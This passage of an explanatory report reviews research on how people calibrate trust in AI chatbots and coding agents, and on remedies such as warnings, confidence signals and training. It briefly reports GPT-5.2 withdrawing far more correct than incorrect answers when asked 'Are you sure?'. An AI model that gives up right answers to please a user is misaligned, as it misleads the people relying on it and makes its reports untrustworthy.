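A chatbot may keep more of people's trust if it corrects its own mistakes. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. The three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when the web page (4.76) or Dr. Kerry (4.79) had corrected it.

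Sen and Lee's comparison shows that people gave Drew some credit for admitting the error. They also conclude that self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged, but their comparison can't show this because they measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake.

A chatbot deserves that credit if it regularly catches its own mistakes. But the researchers had scripted Drew's correction, and users of a real chatbot can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or just giving in to them. When Saadat and Nemzer asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?", it withdrew far more right answers than wrong ones. A user who took each withdrawal as a sign of honesty would trust the model more because of a fault. Proof that a system has improved is a better reason to trust it again, and Sen and Lee cite research in which showing people such an improvement raised their trust above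 its original level.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

Programmers are well placed to learn how far to trust AI, because they can run its code and see many of its errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

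| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

The newer users in the first row had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and those in the second had completed around ten. The figure of over 40% is for users who had reached 750 sessions.

A change in how people supervise the agent could explain why experienced users both approve more in advance and interrupt more often. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who has approved everything in advance has to watch and interrupt. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent.

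Many of the interruptions were not about mistakes, however. In 32% of them, users gave the agent corrections or missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help. The data also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, or how many bad actions they let through. Giving the agent more freedom is evidence that users rely on it more, but that reliance may not be better calibrated.

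The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone had to start about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably given up or used it less, so the average rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if nobody came to trust the agent more. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would distinguish between these explanations.

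Approving each step doesn't guarantee close supervision either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic cites the figure to support a setting that lets the agent work longer without asking. Because this setting is now the default on several plans, leaving an agent unsupervised is weaker evidence that a user has decided to trust it.

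### Developers' trust over several years

Software developers' use of AI has grown while their trust in it has fallen. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33% between 2024 and 2025. Experience with code that was almost right may have lowered trust. But the survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so the fall may also reflect the arrival of more sceptical users.

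Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. Most of this increase may come from a change in the survey's answer options.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
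| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers that begin with "trust". A developer who checks every line could have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy and still truthfully picked the first of those answers in 2026. Our World in Data also notes that the survey isn't a random sample of developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see it.

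The 2026 answers are more informative than a single trust rating because they show what people trust AI to do. Developers' reported use of AI is consistent with those answers. Among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy or run live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). They seem to rely on AI most where they can recognise a mistake and least where a mistake could immediately affect customers. The survey doesn't show whether they learned this from experience or were cautious from the beginning.

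What users learn about an AI tool can also go out of date. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares such tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge. Suppose a user has seen a chatbot get 80 of 100 answers right, and the company then replaces it with a model that is right 95% of the time. If the new model gets 19 of its first 20 answers right and the user adds these to the old tally, they will expect only 82.5% accuracy. Users often can't keep the model they know. Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

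## What helps people rely on AI appropriately

Chatbots change faster than most people can learn their weaknesses, so designers, teachers and employers have looked for ways to help. They have made people wait before accepting an answer, warned them about mistakes, shown them evidence and taught them how language models work. Many of these remedies reduce overreliance, but making the chatbot look unreliable would do that too, and people would then also ignore its right answers. A good remedy helps people reject more of the wrong answers while still following at least as many of the right ones.

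A warning that makes people follow an AI less often in general can leave them with fewer right answers. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the selective user followed the AI on 24 of the 30 questions where only the AI was right and on 4 of the 10 where only the user was right, and got 80 answers right in total. Suppose a warning lowers both rates by ten percentage points. The user gains one right answer and loses three, so the total falls to 78. Lowering only the second rate by ten points would raise the total to 81. General distrust loses even more right answers when the AI is more accurate, because more of the rejected advice is right.

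### Making people stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept advice. Participants made decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI. Some had to make their own decision before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

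These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. But people did better with designs they trusted and liked less, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard, so those most inclined to accept an answer without thinking may gain the least.

Making a decision before seeing the AI's answer isn't a complete safeguard either. In Pesapane's experiment with six radiologists, those who gave their own rating first still often abandoned a correct rating after seeing the AI's.

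### Stepping in when trust is very low or very high

If friction is tiresome, designers could use it only when people need it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with members of the public answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

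Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they would accept its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then changed what the AI showed people at those moments. If someone's trust was below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer. If trust was above 8, the AI added reasons why the answer might be wrong. Both changes worked with the simulated AI, so they repeated the test with a real language model (a small version of Llama 3.1) and 30 people in each group. The table covers moments of low or high trust when the person and the model disagreed.

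| | Ordinary answers | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People rejected right advice less often, and the sum of the two error rates (following wrong advice and rejecting right advice) also fell, from 83.5% to 68.2%. So they had not simply started accepting everything. This remedy comes closer to passing the test than most.

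Timing seems to matter as well as content. Explanations helped less when the AI gave them on every question, and doctors who always saw supporting reasons became less accurate. The researchers suspect that constant explanations expose people to more misleading ones. They also found that a forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message falsely claiming that the AI was thinking didn't help when trust was low.

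Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. People also rated their trust again after every problem, so an explanation on one problem could change whose trust was low on the next. The low-trust moments in the two groups may therefore have involved different kinds of people, which would make the comparison less reliable.

Using this remedy in an ordinary chatbot would be even harder. Few people would rate their trust after every answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it well from behaviour. The estimates from their five methods correlated with people's own ratings at between 0.25 and 0.51. Participants also received outcome feedback after every problem, which most chatbot users don't get.

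High trust is a mistake only if the AI isn't reliable enough to justify it. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, so people who rated their trust in it at 9 or 10 trusted it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may do less harm with a more accurate AI, and suggest comparing a person's trust with the system's reliability instead of using a fixed threshold.

### Warnings and highlighted words

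Many chatbots show a one-line warning that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a warning with two more elaborate remedies. Each of the 400 participants answered two hard questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated by eye how many beans were in two photographed jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o.

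One group saw the AI's advice unchanged, and a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with uncertain words colored red or pink according to the probability the model had assigned them. A fourth saw an argument or calculation that left out the answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The table gives the results for the law-school questions, leaving out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

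| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and leaving the answer implicit both significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Both also seem to have reduced how often people followed right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. If the figures for highlighting are correct, it would do more harm than good with an AI that is usually right. For example, if the AI were right in 75 of 100 disagreements with people, highlighting would stop them from following wrong advice four or five times and right advice about ten times.

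The reminder looks like the best remedy because it improved both figures, but the evidence is weak. Neither improvement was significant by itself, though the ratio of right to wrong advice followed rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The paper compares the remedies with plain advice in 36 ways without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about two would look significant by chance if nothing worked. The reminder was also the same on every answer, so it couldn't help people tell which ones were wrong. It might have made them read more carefully, but they spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no reminder.

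None of the three remedies significantly improved that ratio in the bean-counting task. Leaving out the final number made people much less likely to move towards the AI's estimate, whether it was better than their own (67%, down from 91%) or worse (57%, down from 85%). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort, much as people in the maze experiments left hard routes unchecked.

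The plain advice in this experiment may also have been safer than advice in daily life. Every group answered alone first, and Bo and colleagues point out that this itself makes people think. They also warn that a fixed reminder may stop working once people have seen it many times, whereas each participant in the experiment saw only four pieces of advice.

Other tests of general warnings have had discouraging results. In an experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no notice. In another experiment, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the effect of particular false claims.

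Urging people to be sceptical of an AI's advice can make them perform worse. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

A warning is more useful when it identifies what the AI gets wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and others in which describing where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Someone who knows that a chatbot is often wrong about rare drug pairs can check those answers and accept the rest. But somebody has to find the weak areas first, and a new model may have different ones.

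### Showing the evidence

Readers could judge each claim in an AI's answer for themselves if they could see the evidence. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues describe a system that splits a language model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. It shows which claims have no support and which important claims the answer leaves out.

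The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two texts that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one text and an ordinary interface with links to passages in the papers for the other.

| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
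| Rated usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, but people edited the draft no more than before. With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more left more of its text unchanged (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no such relationship (0.06).

Time pressure is one likely reason, since people who doubt a text still need time to find out what is wrong with it. Participants had a target of about 20 minutes per text. Over half mentioned the lack of time, and one admitted relying on the AI more because of it. Participants also complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen.

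However, the experiment measured reliance by how many words people changed, which doesn't show whether those words were wrong or whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Someone who used PaperTrail to confirm that a paragraph was accurate and then left it alone would count as relying heavily on the AI. With only 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

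*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested much simpler indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most versions had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or some combination of these. One wrong answer recommended starting the drug at 500 milligrams twice a day instead of the correct 100.

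People rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. Among those who saw a confidence label, answers marked high confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low confidence scored 3.62, so the label affected belief about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers had assigned the labels regardless of accuracy, and found no sign that people resisted misleading ones. A reliable label could therefore help a little, but an unreliable one would do about as much harm.

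After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, which is understandable because they no longer needed it to judge the answer. But people lost more trust in the chatbot when a wrong answer had a high-confidence label than when it had a low-confidence one, which gives companies some reason to label answers cautiously.

The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, not whether anyone followed the advice. But the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted confidence scores differently, which would also be a problem in real use. Some took "85% confident" to mean the answer had an 85% chance of being right, while others thought 85% of it was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to.

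Even good evidence helps only people who look at it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did, depending on their own characteristics. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Liao and Sundar's checking button likewise reduced trust only among those who pressed it.

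### Signals that change from case to case

Unlike a fixed warning, a signal that varies with the case can show a doctor which diagnosis to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such a signal with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

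Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three models from different companies gave confidence ratings for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

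Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This useful gain is about half the size of the drop in an earlier trial by the same lead researchers, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, where planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

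The published summary gives only one average for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the signals pass the test. Physicians may have rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. But a gain of 20 points on the three cases where the AI was wrong and a loss of 5 on the three where it was right would produce almost the same average. If the AI were wrong in only one case out of 20, those same changes would lower physicians' average by nearly 4 points. Separate scores for right and wrong recommendations would show whether the signals pass.

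The signals may also have been more accurate in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which could make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. If all three models rated the same false claim as true, the light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and give the physician a new reason to accept it.

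The trial tested the accuracy reminder and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The light seems more likely to help people tell right advice from wrong, since the reminder was the same for every case. But the reminder may also have helped by giving physicians something to compare each rating with.

### Lessons about AI

Schools could try to prepare people before they use a chatbot. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly chose some students in their last year of high school to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

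Students adopted 52.1% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, and reading the lesson text did not significantly reduce that share. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, students who had read it also ignored more of the correct recommendations. They may have learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes but not how to recognise them.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers and practised judging and improving questions to a chatbot. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

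| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a suggested question that lacked information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used a suggested question that was complete | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The first two rows are encouraging because the pupils rejected more bad questions without clearly rejecting more good ones. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also better reflected the quality of the question. But the groups did not differ significantly on a formal measure of how well they told good questions from bad. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act when they noticed a problem.

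The school assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Among the 116 who remained, the improvement in the final score was modest.

The two lessons also had different aims. Puppart and Aru measured whether students rejected wrong answers, while the workshop study mostly measured how pupils handled poor questions. It may be easier to teach people what a good question needs than how to spot mistakes in a subject they are still learning.

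Longer training doesn't make people immune to errors either, since planted errors still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in the earlier trial.

### Pointing out a decision instead of making it

All these remedies concern answers the AI has already given. An AI could instead tell people which decision needs their attention and leave the decision to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as important but suggested no move. Players also played without help.

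Players chose better moves at critical moments when the AI recommended a move or only marked the moment as critical than when they had no help. They did best at those moments when they saw a recommended move, but they then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. When the AI only marked the moment, players thought for longer and also played better afterwards. The researchers suggest that receiving a move interrupts a player's own thinking.

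How much players gained from being told that a position was critical depended on their skill. Experts got over 70% of the benefit that a recommended move would have given them. Weaker players gained less, since knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if they can't find the right move. The person with the headache is more like a weak player. If a chatbot only warned them to look closely at the combination of tablets, they would still need a pharmacist, although that might be the best advice.

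The chess AI was extremely accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether marking a decision protects people from wrong advice. A signal that doesn't suggest a move can't recommend a bad one, but the AI can still mark the wrong moment or miss a critical one. People who wait for a signal could then make omission errors, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did when their automated aid gave no alert.

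The experiment does show a drawback that the test doesn't measure. A player who accepts a correct move from the AI has relied on it appropriately by every measure in the first part of this report, but may still be less prepared for the next decision. This matters much more to someone who will soon have to work without the AI than to someone who only wants a single answer.

### What developers and the law ask for

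Developers also set rules for how their models should treat people's trust. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Anthropic accepts people relying on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This link between trust and reliability is close to what researchers mean by trust calibration.

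OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Versions from 2025 ranked possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Models were also supposed to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to take into account how harmful a mistake would be.

This ranking fits the evidence well because it treats hedging on a right answer as a drawback. A model that hedged every answer would avoid confident mistakes but would also never give a confident right answer, much as general warnings can make people reject good advice. The standard is hard to meet because, as Gani and colleagues found, a model can sound just as decisive when it is usually wrong. People who read a confidence figure as proof that the AI has already checked its answer will also misuse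 even an accurate figure.

Both companies also set limits on dependence. Anthropic's constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, while a student may. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to undermine people's real-world relationships and responsibilities. The experiments on remedies provide little evidence about whether these rules work, since most lasted a single session. The chess results do support the distinction between wanting an answer and wanting to improve, because the form of help that was best for one move was worse for later moves.

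Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include some systems used in hiring, education and medicine, but generally not a chatbot answering an ordinary question. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

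The awareness requirement has the weakest evidence behind it. The medical students who saw a warning took ChatGPT's advice as often as before, and the high school students who read about its limits still followed its incorrect advice. In Skitka's experiment, explaining automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A provider that only adds a paragraph about automation bias to the manual has little reason to expect better decisions.

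Information about a system's limits is more promising when it is specific, as in the research by Cabrera and others. Overseers need the power to reverse an output, but when errors are rare, reversing every answer that looks wrong can do more harm than good, as in the clinic example. They also need enough time. Without it, they may leave a text they distrust unchanged, as the NASA researchers did.

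Organisations can't avoid responsibility just by giving a warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers for failing to check AI-invented citations in documents they filed.

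A provider or employer could test whether oversight is effective by giving overseers a mixture of right and wrong outputs and recording how often they accept each kind. If all the outputs were wrong, an overseer who rejected everything would get the highest score. The wrong outputs should resemble the system's real mistakes and be about as rare.
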